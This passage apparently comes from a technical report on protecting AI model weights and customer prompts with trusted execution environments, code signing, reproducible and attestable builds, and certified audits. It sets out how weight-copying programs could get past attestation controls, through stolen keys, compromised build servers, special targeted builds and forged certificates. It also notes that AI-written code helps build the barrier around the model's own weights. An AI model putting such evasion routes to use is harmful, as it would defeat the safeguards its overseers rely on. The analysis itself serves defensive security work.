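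The usual protection for a signing key is a hardware security module, a device that signs with the key but never exports it. For release builds, Intel describes a two-step method that keeps the private key in a secure facility and adds the signature to the program afterwards. In Google's tutorial, Primus can keep its key either in a file or in a key management service. A hardware security module prevents the key from being copied, but it signs whatever an authorised computer submits, so an attacker who controls that computer can obtain signatures without stealing the key.

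OpenAI had to consider both possibilities in 2026. On March 31, attackers with suspected links to North Korea compromised Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026). OpenAI's automated process for signing Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious version. That process had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop and three other products.

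According to Penligent (2026), OpenAI concluded from the timing of events that the attackers had probably not taken the certificate, but treated it as compromised and replaced it. In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had altered its software and gave Mac users four weeks to update. The cause, according to Adventures in Nodeland, was that OpenAI's configuration referred to a component by a movable label instead of the hash of an exact version, and set no minimum age for new packages.

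The certificate protected desktop applications, not model weights, but a key server would have the same problem. Once the developer removes K from the rule, the key server rejects every good build signed with K as well as the thief's programs. To keep the good builds working, the developer has to re-sign and redistribute them before removing K, and the thief can use K in the meantime.

### Compromised build servers

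The attackers who broke into SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, got the company to sign their back door without needing its signing key. They placed a program on its build server that waited for a build of the company's Orion product to start, swapped one source file for a version with a back door, and restored the original when the build finished. SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. A reviewer who read the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds said in December 2020 that up to 18,000 customers might have installed the affected updates. The White House later said the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

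A more recent attack also got past a newer safeguard. TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On May 11, 2026, an attacker used TanStack's own release pipeline to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages to npm, a public package registry, within six minutes. The attacker stole no npm passwords, and every maintainer used two-factor login, according to Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026). One of the affected packages has more than 12.7 million downloads a week.

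The malicious packages all had valid build provenance, a signed record in the SLSA format of where and how a file was built. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance. The records were accurate because the official pipeline had produced the files. A key server that required both a signature and provenance would have accepted a malicious inference program built this way.

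Developers can make such attacks harder by isolating the build server, fixing each library to an exact version and refusing packages that are only hours old. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that after the Axios incident the company strengthened protection for credentials in its build pipeline and introduced a minimum age for packages. A waiting period works only if someone else discovers the malicious version before the period ends, and fixing a version doesn't help if that version is already malicious. Neither measure would have stopped the SolarWinds attackers, who tampered with the company's own code on its own machine. To detect the tampering, someone would have had to build the same source on a separate machine and compare the results.

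### Dishonest and coerced signers

A dishonest employee with access to the signing service can approve a program that copies the weights. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve each signing request, but if software enforces this requirement, an administrator of the signing service may be able to switch it off. Threshold signatures enforce it cryptographically by dividing the private key among several people, so that no one person has enough of it to sign.

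SGX uses RSA signatures. To sign a hash, the signer raises it to a secret power, divides by a public number and keeps the remainder. For example, if the secret power is 7, the public number is 33 and the hash is 5, the signature is 14, because 5⁷ is 78,125 and dividing that by 33 leaves 14. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to a public power, which is 3 here, and dividing by 33 again. 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, the original hash.

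The number 7 can be split between two employees, with one holding 3 and the other 4. The first computes 5³, which leaves a remainder of 26, and the second computes 5⁴, which leaves 31. Multiplying 26 by 31 gives 806, which leaves 14. The two employees have produced the ordinary signature without revealing their numbers to each other. More elaborate versions let any two of three people sign, so work can continue when one is ill.

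The signature looks the same as one made by a single person, so existing hardware accepts it without modification. For the same reason, a hospital cannot tell from MRSIGNER whether one person holds the key or five people share it, and must take the developer's word. A rule requiring separate signatures from separate organisations would be easier to check, but an SGX report has room for only one signer.

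Several approvers also add little if they all depend on the same information. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, where a transfer needed approval from several people. The thieves had tampered with the web application the approvers used to review transfers, so it displayed a routine transaction while the approvers signed a different one. People who approve a build face a similar risk because they sign a hash, which nobody can read. If they all rely on the build server to identify the program behind the hash, whoever controls the server can deceive them all.

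Governments can also pressure a signer. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI wanted a special version of the phone's operating system without the limits on guessing passcodes. Only Apple could provide it, because iPhones run only operating systems that Apple has signed. Apple refused and challenged the order. The government dropped the case the next month after someone else found a way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether Apple could be forced to sign.

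Splitting a signing key among a company's employees would not help much against a court order to sign code, since the order is addressed to the company. Splitting it among organisations in different countries might help, because no single court could compel enough of them to sign. But the developer would then need foreign organisations to cooperate on every urgent fix, and might lose the single accountable authority that made signer approval attractive.

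### A special build for one target

The FBI asked for software that would run on only one phone, so other iPhone owners would have had no reason to notice it. A developer that signs its own builds could target a hospital in the same way, by giving most customers a program that only runs inference and giving the hospital a build that also records its prompts. Both builds would have signer K, product P and an acceptable version, so the hospital's check would succeed. An auditor who examined the other customers' build would find nothing wrong.

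A signing service can refuse to sign two different builds with the same product and version number. This would stop an employee acting alone, but not a developer that had decided to deceive a customer, because the developer runs the signing service. The report still contains the exact measurement, though a rule that checks only K does not use it. The hospital can keep the measurement as evidence and later compare it with what other customers received.

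The same weakness can expose the weights without any intent to deceive. Suppose an engineer needs a diagnostic build that prints selected weights on one test machine, and the developer signs it as product P. The signature doesn't restrict the build to that machine, so the provider's administrator can run a copy on any server whose reports the key server accepts. The developer can prevent this by giving diagnostic builds a different product ID or key, or, on Nitro, by also requiring the right account role through PCR3. These precautions work only if somebody applies them every time.

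### Code review when models write the code

A developer that says its signed code has been reviewed usually means that a second engineer read each change. The amount of code to review has grown quickly at AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers still read everything but spent no more time on review than before, each line would get about an eighth of the review time. They probably have more time to read now that they type less, and Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Still, it expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with Claude.

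Anthropic has partly automated code review by having Claude check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that such a review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. That is useful, but those bugs were presumably accidental, and a deliberately hidden back door should be harder to find. When a version of Claude also wrote the change, the reviewer may share its blind spots, so its approval is weaker evidence than an independent reader's.

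The 80 percent figure is for Anthropic's whole codebase, and the share may be different for the code that handles weights. If a model writes that code, it helps build the barrier around its own weights. The signature on such a change is the same whether the person who approved it read every line or read only another model's summary and saw that the tests passed.

A developer could reserve one signing key for programs that handle weights, and use it only after two people have read every changed line. As long as the developer kept to this procedure, the key server could infer from K that the review had taken place. Such a review is realistic for the developer's own code if it changes rarely, but K also covers the much larger body of third-party software in the same TEE.

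## Approval of exact builds

A developer that doesn't want its weights to depend on a signing key can give the key server a list of measurements. The rule is then:

accept if measurement ∈ L and debugging = off

L is the list of approved measurements, and ∈ means "is on". The rule doesn't need to check the signer, product ID or version number, because each measurement belongs to a single build. It does need to check that debug mode is off. An SGX program has the same MRENCLAVE in debug mode as in normal operation, so if the rule checked only the list, an administrator could run an approved program in debug mode and read its memory.

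Suppose L contains only the current inference program's measurement. The two rules then give the same result for five of the seven programs in the signer-approval table. They differ on the next release and on the malicious program signed with the developer's stolen key. Signer approval accepts both, while exact-build approval refuses the next release until someone adds its measurement to L and continues to refuse the malicious program.

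A thief with the signing key can sign any program he writes, but no key server will have that program's measurement on its list. The developer also recovers more easily from the theft. After the Axios compromise, OpenAI had to replace a certificate that its legitimate applications depended on. A key server that approves exact builds ignores the signature, so a developer could stop using a stolen key the same day and keep every legitimate build running.

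Each party can also keep its own list of approved builds. The developer's key server releases the data key only to builds on the developer's list, and the hospital's software sends prompts only to builds on the hospital's list. A build therefore receives both the weights and the prompts only if it is on both lists. The developer can't give the hospital a special build that records prompts unless the hospital lists it, even if a court orders the developer alone to do so. Under signer approval, the hospital could discover such a build only after sending it prompts.

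The hospital gains much less if it has no idea what the builds on its list do.

### Who supplies the reference values

In their 2004 paper *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble criticised an early form of attestation, designed for personal computers with a TPM. The scheme assumed that anyone who received a valid set of hashes could work out whether the computer was trustworthy. They thought this very difficult, perhaps impossible, for a machine with a full operating system and many applications. They argued that the person checking is interested in the configuration's properties, such as whether the computer keeps its processes strictly separate, rather than in the configuration itself.

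Imamura's warning that a hash only identifies a program comes from this paper, which gives more space to two other complaints. Content providers could use the hashes to shut out rival systems such as Linux, and a routine patch could make data unreadable if its owner had locked it to the old configuration. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) states explicitly that a correct measurement does not necessarily imply that the machine has the security properties the verifier wants.

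How far this objection applies to the hospital depends on what the developer publishes. If the developer publishes the source code and the build is reproducible, the hospital can check the program itself. If the developer publishes only the compiled program, the hospital could pay a specialist to analyze it, though compiled code is hard to read. If the developer publishes neither, the hospital has to trust the developer about as much as it would under signer approval, except that the developer can't later change the program without the hospital's approval.

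The developer is often in a similar position with its own suppliers. A protected virtual machine contains firmware, a boot loader, a kernel and applications, which may come from several vendors. According to slides from a 2024 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, any of those vendors can attack by supplying the reference value of a malicious file if builds are not reproducible. A company can avoid this by compiling everything from source, but its own customers must then trust the company.

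Sadeghi and Stüble's remedy was property-based attestation, in which a machine proves that it has a certain property without revealing its exact configuration. In Chen and colleagues' version, a certifier examines a configuration and signs a certificate linking it to a property. The machine then proves that it has a valid certificate matching its measurements, and the verifier learns only the property. After a patch, the machine needs a new certificate, but the verifier's rule stays the same.

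This suits a consumer who fears that a music company will reject Linux, but it suits the hospital less well, because the hospital no longer knows which build ran and has to trust the certifier. Imamura observes that such a certificate proves that the certifier signed it, but not that the certifier inspected anything. In effect, it is signer approval with a more specific promise. Sadeghi and Stüble saw part of this problem and wanted misbehaviour by the certifier to be detectable. They hoped that programs would eventually carry proofs of their own properties, but in 2004 they thought nobody could yet specify the desired properties precisely enough.

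Most later work keeps the exact measurement and tries to connect it to source code that someone can read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider two arrangements for an inference program's source. The model owner and the cloud provider can own it jointly, so that both can check that the program doesn't leak their secrets, or they can make it open source, so that the hospital can check too. In both cases, somebody still has to show that the program in the TEE was built from the source they checked.

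### Reproducible builds

With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file, bit for bit. One party builds the inference program and publishes it. The others build it too, compare the hashes of their copies with the hash of the published file, and throw their copies away. If the hashes match, the publisher can't have added anything during compilation.

Two people who compile the same source today usually get different files. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, and Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, list common reasons:

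- The compiler writes the current date and time into the file.
- The linker, which joins the compiled pieces, records the full path of the folder it worked in.
- Several compilation jobs run in parallel and finish in a different order each time.
- An archive tool stores files in whatever order the disk happens to list them.
- A tool copies uninitialised memory, which contains leftovers from other work, into its output.

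The build time, file order and folder paths need not affect what a program does, but a change in any of them changes its hash. An engineer working in a folder called "anna" and an auditor working in one called "ben" could get different hashes from identical source code. Developers can remove most such differences by using a fixed build time, sorting the files and deleting the paths.

Signatures made during the build are harder to deal with. A firmware image, for example, may contain a boot loader that the build process signs before packaging the rest. Common signature algorithms use a fresh random number each time, so the signature changes with every build, and making that number predictable can leak the private key. If the key is in a hardware security module that outsiders cannot use, they cannot repeat the signing step at all.

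Using the same build environment doesn't guarantee an identical file either. Nix, a tool for managing software packages, lets a developer specify the exact source, libraries, compiler and build instructions, so another machine can use the same ones. But as Arko and Asad explain, a compiler that writes the time into its output will still produce a different file on each run.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic identify three stages in building a program for a TEE, each of which must be reproducible. First, a compiler such as gcc turns the source code into a program, though this stage isn't needed for languages like Python. Then a tool such as Docker puts the program and its libraries into a container image. Finally, another tool packages the container as a TEE image, such as the image file that AWS Nitro Enclaves load. (In Google's Confidential Space, the last stage is signing the container's measurements.)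 If Docker stamps each container with its creation time, the auditor's image will differ from the developer's even when their compiled programs match exactly. The Nitro register PCR0 covers the whole image, so the auditor gets a different value and can't easily tell whether the cause is a harmless timestamp or a back door. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the build tool Bazel can make container images for Confidential Space reproducibly.

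The libraries have to be reproducible too. If one isn't, its users must either persuade its maintainers to fix it or maintain a corrected copy. Hugenroth and colleagues report that Debian, a version of Linux assembled from thousands of packages, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The share of packages that Debian could not reproduce fell from 6.1 percent in its 2017 release to 2.0 percent in its 2023 release, and they suspect that the remaining ones are especially difficult to make reproducible.

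A developer can avoid much of this work by copying precompiled libraries into the image and pinning each one by its hash. An auditor who copies in the same libraries gets the same measurement, but hasn't checked that any of them was built from its published source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty container and adding only what the program needs, which at least reduces the number of such files.

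A matching rebuild verifies that the outputs agree but not what ran during the build, as Muto and Suzaki (2026) note in *Attestable Build Chain*. If the developer and the auditor both use a compiler that secretly inserts a back door, their builds will match and both will contain it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described such a compiler in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. It adds the back door to a chosen program, and when it compiles a clean copy of its own source, it gives the new compiler the same hidden behavior, so reading the source code won't reveal it. David Wheeler later proposed recompiling the suspect compiler with a second, trusted one and comparing the results, but that requires already having a trusted compiler.

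An attacker may also use a more ordinary method, such as tampering with build tools or source archives. Speakers at the 2016 Black Hat security conference showed that some tools for building SGX programs were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the network could have replaced them. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression package that many Linux systems include, the attacker put a malicious file into the release archive but not into the public source repository. Two auditors who built from that archive could have produced identical builds that both contained the back door.

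Hugenroth and colleagues argue that reproducible builds improve security only when independent builders keep checking the files that people receive. A hospital is unlikely to compile a Linux kernel and a machine learning library for each of its supplier's releases, so it will probably rely on an auditor to rebuild them. If the program is public, the hospital can choose the auditor or use several.

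### How far AI services get

*OpenPcc* compares confidential inference designs on seven properties, including reproducible builds. It gives Apple's Private Cloud Compute partial credit because Apple publishes the software images that its servers run but only part of the source and the build process, so researchers can inspect an image but can't rebuild it. It gives no credit to Google's Private AI Compute or to Anthropic's design, for which it found neither source nor compiled programs. The Anthropic design it rates is from the white paper with Pattern Labs, which was published without a working implementation, so the rating is weak evidence about Anthropic's own services.

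Three academic prototypes get full marks because their source is public, but none of them is a complete service that a company could deploy. *OpenPcc* also gives itself full marks, but its description of the client leaves unclear whether the client checks the kernel and the inference program. The client checks Intel's MRTD register, which in this system holds the hash of the virtual machine's firmware. The kernel and the inference program load later, so TDX would normally record them in its runtime registers, which the paper doesn't list among the client's checks. The paper's security analysis nevertheless claims that the measurements cover the firmware, the kernel and the application code. If the client checked only MRTD, a reproducible inference program would give the user little assurance, because a different program could start from the same firmware.

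*OpenPcc* also runs on CUDA, the software that lets programs use NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA distributes much of CUDA only in compiled form, so an outsider who rebuilds the image has to copy those files in and trust NVIDIA about what they contain. The same is true of almost any inference program that runs on NVIDIA hardware.

### Binary comparison and outside builders

When a build isn't reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using binary analysis to compare the compiled program with its source. An auditor can compile the source and use a tool such as BinDiff to match the functions in the resulting program with those in the developer's compiled program. If the two programs differ only in a timestamp and a few file paths, the auditor can explain every difference.

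An auditor has to judge larger differences, because the tool finds them but can't reliably distinguish the harmless ones. A slightly different compiler may rearrange thousands of instructions without changing what they do, and a back door may need only one altered instruction, such as the check that controls whether the program accepts a debugging command. Even a careful analysis therefore doesn't prove that the two programs behave identically. Anyone who doubts the auditor's opinion has to repeat the work, and the next release may need a new analysis.

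Alternatively, the three parties could let an outside organisation or an open-source project build the program. An outside builder has less reason than the developer to want the hospital's prompts, and less reason than the cloud provider to want the weights. But its build server can still be hacked, and nobody has shown that the published program came from the published source. Using several outside builders doesn't solve this, because if the build isn't reproducible, each builder produces a different measurement and can vouch only for its own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect the outside builder to support its program with a reproducible build or binary analysis, and warn users to check that assurances from the open-source community are legitimate.

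### Attestable builds

Hugenroth and colleagues put the build itself inside a TEE. The hardware then certifies that a certain source produced a certain file, and nobody has to repeat the build to check. The process works as follows:

1. A new TEE starts from a public image, which contains the compilers and a small supervising program.
2. The supervisor opens a sandbox, a restricted area inside the TEE. The sandbox downloads the source and build instructions and sends the supervisor their hash.
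3. The sandbox follows the build instructions and sends the supervisor the hash of the finished file.
4. The supervisor requests an attestation report containing the TEE's own measurements, the hash of the source and the hash of the finished file. This report is the build certificate.
5. The TEE shuts down, so nothing remains that could affect the next build.

The sandbox is necessary because build instructions are programs and may be malicious. Without it, they could tamper with the supervisor and replace the source hash with that of a harmless project. The supervisor therefore accepts only one source hash, and only before the instructions start to run. It can safely accept the hash of the finished file from the sandbox, because the user will check the file they receive against that hash.

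Hugenroth and colleagues tested a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, using five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible, four other small projects, and two large ones (the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler). None of the projects needed changes to its source code. Connecting a project to the system usually took fewer than ten lines in a configuration file.

| Project | Sandbox on an ordinary server | Attestable build | Attestable build with a hardened sandbox |
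|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven projects | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 14 min |
| Clang | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| NeoVim, a text editor | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |

Across the whole set, build time increases by 14 percent with the standard sandbox and 62 percent with the hardened one. Starting the TEE adds about 42 seconds to each build, though an operator can avoid the wait by keeping some TEEs running. NeoVim compiled faster inside the TEE than outside it, probably because the TEE keeps all its files in memory. These delays look small for a developer that releases an inference program every week or two.

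Hugenroth and colleagues believe that their system would have prevented the SolarWinds attack or made it easier to detect, since an altered build machine has a different measurement. The system also works for secret source code, which reproducible builds don't help outsiders check. The hospital sees only a hash of the source, but an auditor who has read the code under a confidentiality agreement can confirm that the hash matches it.

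The user now has to trust the image that the build TEE starts from, which contains the compilers. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first such image reproducibly, but leave that for later. Arko and Asad say that Kettle, a build system from their company Confidential.ai, does this. Anyone can rebuild the Kettle image from public source, check that its measurement matches the published one, and put that measurement on a list of approved builders. This limits the hard work of making software reproducible to the build system, instead of every inference program it builds. Kettle's makers acknowledge that it proves where a program came from, but not that the source is safe.

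The user also has to trust the hardware, and the research on *TEE.fail* gives reason to doubt it. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to corrupt a build has to interfere while it runs, which leaves little time. But someone who has extracted a machine's attestation key can at any time sign a certificate for a build that never took place. Hugenroth and colleagues propose revoking every certificate from the affected machines and repeating the builds on newer hardware, which works only after somebody has noticed the theft.

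If the program is also reproducible, its developer can run the same build in TEEs from three manufacturers and publish all three certificates. A user who requires all three certificates to agree is safe as long as any one manufacturer's hardware is sound. But the manufacturers may share weaknesses, as *TEE.fail* affected both Intel and AMD machines.

A mathematical proof could in principle replace the hardware. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) applies this idea to compilers, so that a developer could prove that a specific compiler turned specific source code into a specific program. Imamura considers current proof systems too slow for something as large as a typical software build, because the work needed to produce a proof grows with the amount of computation it covers.

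### Certifying tests on secret source code

A build certificate connects a measurement to a source hash. If the source is secret and the hospital has no auditor of its own, it cannot judge the code from either hash. In October 2026, Imamura proposed to address this with an attestable audit, in which a second TEE tests the same source and certifies the results. The tests can include fuzzing (running the program on many unusual inputs to make it fail), automated searches for known kinds of flaw, formal proofs, or a review by an AI model.

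The builder and the auditor are both programs in TEEs, and both must be open to inspection. The developer's inference program can stay secret.

Suppose the developer wants to assure the hospital that its program never writes prompts to disk or sends them anywhere except to the model. The auditor program runs a taint analysis, which follows data through the code to see where it can end up. With two-digit numbers in place of real hashes, the two certificates might contain the following:

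| | Build certificate | Audit certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the source | 61 | 61 |
| Hash of the build settings | 24 | 24 |
| Measurement of the finished program | 46 | |
| Test performed | | Taint analysis, with its full settings |
| Result | | No forbidden path found |

The audit certificate also has room for the hash of any private supporting material, such as a formal proof, which this example doesn't need.

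The hospital computes the measurements of the builder and the auditor from their public releases. It then checks that each certificate has a valid hardware signature, came from the right program, and contains source hash 61 and settings hash 24. Finally, it requests a fresh attestation report from the TEE that will receive its prompts. If that report contains measurement 46, the hospital can conclude, without seeing the source code, that the running program was built from code in which the taint analysis found no forbidden path.

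A dishonest developer could try to mix certificates from different programs:

| What the developer does | What the hospital sees | Why it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Audits clean source but builds from a version that records prompts | Source hash 62 in the build certificate, 61 in the audit certificate | The sources differ |
| Uses the same source for both, but switches on recording through a build setting | Settings hash 25 in the build certificate, 24 in the audit certificate | The settings differ |
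| Obtains honest certificates, then runs another program | Measurement 49 from the running TEE | The build certificate has 46 |
| Alters the auditor so that every program passes | An unfamiliar measurement for the auditor | The public release has a different one |

This is a form of property-based attestation in Sadeghi and Stüble's sense. The certifier here is a program whose measurement anyone can check, so its certificate shows that the test ran. The hospital also knows the exact measurement of the build that receives its prompts, which it would not know under the 2006 protocol.

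The method can also test the model. In one of Imamura's examples, the inference program is open source and only the weights are secret. The auditor, in a TEE with a suitable AI chip, measures how well the model resists prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. It certifies the score together with the hash of the weights. The inference program later hashes the weights it loads and includes the result in its attestation evidence, so a customer can check that the model answering its prompts is the one the auditor tested.

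### The prototype and the limits of certified tests

Imamura's prototype is much more modest than these examples. It runs in Intel SGX with Gramine, software that lets ordinary programs run there with little modification. It checks a Python script's syntax and scans the script with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes. It then produces a valid SGX report that covers the results and the script's hash. The prototype shows that a TEE can issue an audit certificate using existing tools. It does not include the attestable build or the hospital's side of the exchange. Its certificate also lacks the hash of the build settings that the hospital would need to match it to a build certificate.

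A scan with Bandit would also be weak evidence about an inference program. Bandit looks for patterns such as risky function calls and passwords written into the code, so a developer could probably record prompts with ordinary file operations without triggering a warning. Fuzzing and formal proofs provide stronger evidence, but fuzzing shows only that the program didn't fail on the inputs tried, and a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Imamura lets the customer decide how much weight to give a result.

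Developers can also choose which results to show. A developer could fail forty-nine audits, pass the fiftieth and send the hospital only the last certificate, which would be genuine. Imamura calls this selective disclosure and recommends that customers specify the tests and settings they require. A hospital would need expert help to do that well. Even then, the developer could keep adjusting its code until it passed the tests, without removing the behaviour they were meant to catch.

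A malicious compiler inside the builder defeats the whole chain. The auditor finds nothing wrong with source 61, and the builder correctly certifies that source 61 produced measurement 46, but the compiler has added a back door to the build. Imamura's defence is that the builder is public, so people can inspect it. Inspection helps against a crude alteration, but the source code of a compiler of the kind Thompson described would look clean, so inspectors would have to trace the earlier compilers used to build it.

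A developer that runs the auditor on its own server can forge certificates with an attack like *TEE.fail*. Imamura therefore wants a neutral third party to provide the hardware and suggests cloud providers, whose data centres are hard for outsiders to enter. In the hospital's case, a second provider with no part in the service would be more neutral than the one that runs the model.

Certificates also become invalid when a chip manufacturer withdraws trust from the old firmware version they were issued under, and the developer then has to repeat the builds and audits on updated machines. Attestable builds don't have to be reproducible, but if they are, the new build has the same measurement and the running program can stay in place. Otherwise, the measurement changes and the developer has to replace the program even though its source hasn't changed.

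Lastly, the certificates cover only the built program, not the libraries that the program loads from the virtual machine when it starts. Fixing a library's version during the build doesn't help, because someone can replace the installed copy afterwards. Imamura proposes using ordinary attestation to cover the surrounding system. For a container, the hospital would have to check separately that the virtual machine runs the expected container software and policy engine, the component that decides which containers may start.

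## A fixed base that admits approved programs

Exact-build approval suits a program that rarely changes, but parts of an inference program change often. Designers can deal with this by dividing the code in the TEE into two layers. The lower layer, or base, is small and can stay the same for months, so the key server approves it by its exact measurement. The base then applies a second rule to every program that someone asks it to run. In a simple version, the two rules are:

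key server: accept if measurement = 31 and debugging = off

base: run a program if signer = K

The number 31 is a made-up measurement of the base, and K is again the hash of the developer's public key. The base's files contain K, so substituting a different key changes the measurement.

Suppose the base runs inference program 58 in March and a corrected version, 72, in April. The attestation report contains the base's measurement, 31, in both months, so nobody has to edit the key server's rule. In May, a thief with the developer's signing key loads program 90, which copies the weights. The report still contains 31. If the machine has been running since March, the key server released the data key before program 90 existed.

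The key server's list now has one entry, which admits every program that has been or will be signed with K. The list alone looks like very strict exact-build approval, so an outsider has to read the base's code to discover that it admits programs by signer. The base could contain a list of exact hashes instead of K, but adding a program would then change the base's measurement, and the developer would have to update the key servers each time.

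The base could remedy this by adding each program's hash to a measurement register before starting it, as IMA does with files. The key server could ignore that register, while a hospital could request a fresh report to see which programs had run.

The split is still worthwhile because an auditor can read a small base line by line, and its developer has a realistic chance of making its build reproducible. The base can also control how the programs above it communicate with the outside, which limits what a bad program can do.

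### Anthropic's trusted loader

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design of this kind that the company was developing for its own service. The base is a trusted loader, a small program that decrypts weights and passes them to the AI chip. It runs in its own virtual machine, which the hypervisor keeps separate from the rest of the inference server. The server uses the loader, which Anthropic calls a "virtual accelerator", as if it were an AI chip that accepts programs and encrypted data and returns encrypted results.

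A hospital's prompt would pass through the system like this:

1. The API server, which handles customers' requests, decrypts the prompt, converts it into tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and encrypts them again.
2. The inference server receives the encrypted tokens and asks the loader to process them.
3. The loader decrypts the tokens and sends them to the AI chip, which runs the model.
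4. The loader encrypts the answer and returns it through the inference server and the API server to the hospital.

The API server can therefore read the hospital's prompts, and Anthropic's description doesn't cover that server's security. The unencrypted weights never reach the API server or the untrusted part of the inference server.

The loader runs a program only if Anthropic's secure build server has signed it, which is supposed to guarantee that several engineers have reviewed the code. In October 2024, Anthropic had already listed mandatory review of production code among its planned controls on access to the weights. Most of the inference server stays outside this process, so engineers can change it freely. Three changes to the service might need approval as follows:

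| Change | Where the code runs | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| A new way of grouping prompts into batches | Untrusted inference server | None from the loader or key server |
| A faster way to multiply matrices | Virtual accelerator | The build server's signature |
| A correction to the decryption code | Trusted loader | A new measurement at the key server |

Anthropic aims to keep the weights and prompts confidential as long as the loader runs correctly, whatever the rest of the system does. "The rest of the system" can't include the signed programs, because they compute with the unencrypted weights. An attacker who controls the build server can get a malicious program into the virtual accelerator without tampering with the loader.

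Anthropic put the loader on the host computer because not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing. The company uses several kinds of chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* lists Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, and notes that the TPUs did not yet fully support confidential computing.

The design had a large gap in 2025. Ideally, the hardware would encrypt the loader's memory so that the hypervisor couldn't read it, but Anthropic said the features for sharing encrypted memory with an AI chip were not yet well established. In the meantime, it would rely on its compute providers to secure the physical data centres and the hypervisor software. A dishonest administrator who controlled the hypervisor could therefore have read the weights from the loader's memory without a signed program. The loader would still have protected the weights from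 an outsider who broke into the inference server, and from Anthropic engineers who worked only on the untrusted code.

Anthropic called the work "just a sketch of our research" and said it was too soon to predict what it would offer. The hardware has improved since. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, its HGX B200 and B300 systems can protect up to eight linked GPUs and encrypt the traffic between them. NVIDIA's own best-case measurement put inference at 98 percent of normal speed. These protections don't help with models that run on other companies' chips.

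In October 2026, Anthropic reported on related security work in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It had built a prototype, running on production inference, that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one harmless glitch. The company planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon. It added goals for data-centre and platform security, two areas in which it had relied on its providers, because it was building its own data centres and running more machines without a provider's hypervisor.

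The public roadmap doesn't mention the trusted loader, but Anthropic removes sensitive details from it, so outsiders can't tell whether the loader is in use. Checking outputs against the weights can't replace controlling the code, because a program could answer every prompt correctly with the right weights while copying them.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September 2026, let customers keep the logs used to detect misuse in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, 2026). The safeguards don't hide prompts from Anthropic while the model is processing them. In November 2026, OpenAI was testing a service that would hide prompts during processing, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

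### Exact hashes in a container policy

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs containers inside protected virtual machines. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* recommends it to companies that want to run another developer's secret model on their own machines. The base is the virtual machine's initial image, which includes a policy engine and the software that runs containers. The policy is a separate file that lists the digest, or hash, of each container allowed to run.

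When the host launches the virtual machine, it puts the policy's hash in a field of the attestation report reserved for such data. AMD calls this field HOST_DATA, and Intel calls it MR_CONFIG_ID. The host then passes the policy itself to the policy engine. The engine hashes this copy, compares the result with the field, and starts containers only if the two match.

Imamura gives three checks for the verifier:

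1. The launch measurement matches its reference value, so the expected container software and policy engine are running.
2. The policy field matches the hash of the expected policy.
3. The container digest in that policy matches the reference value for the expected container.

A dishonest host could replace the policy engine with one that does not enforce policies, but this would change the launch measurement. The host could instead keep the genuine engine and write its own policy that admits its own container. The engine would accept that policy only if the host put the policy's hash in the report, where the verifier would notice it. If the host reported the genuine policy's hash but supplied its own policy, the engine would not start the container.

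The check on the container digest matters most to someone who didn't write the policy. For example, a hospital that receives the expected policy hash from the developer would have to read the policy to learn which container it admits.

Checking only the launch measurement gives a key server almost no protection. The host chooses the policy, and the hardware records the policy's hash without checking whether the policy is acceptable. If the administrator supplies a policy that names their own weight-copying container, the genuine engine will therefore admit it.

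When the developer releases a new container, its digest changes, and so does the hash of any policy that names it. The key server's rule then needs the new policy hash, as with any exact-build approval. But reviewers only have to examine the new container and a short policy, because the base is unchanged. Many services could also share one base, which would give more people a reason to inspect it.

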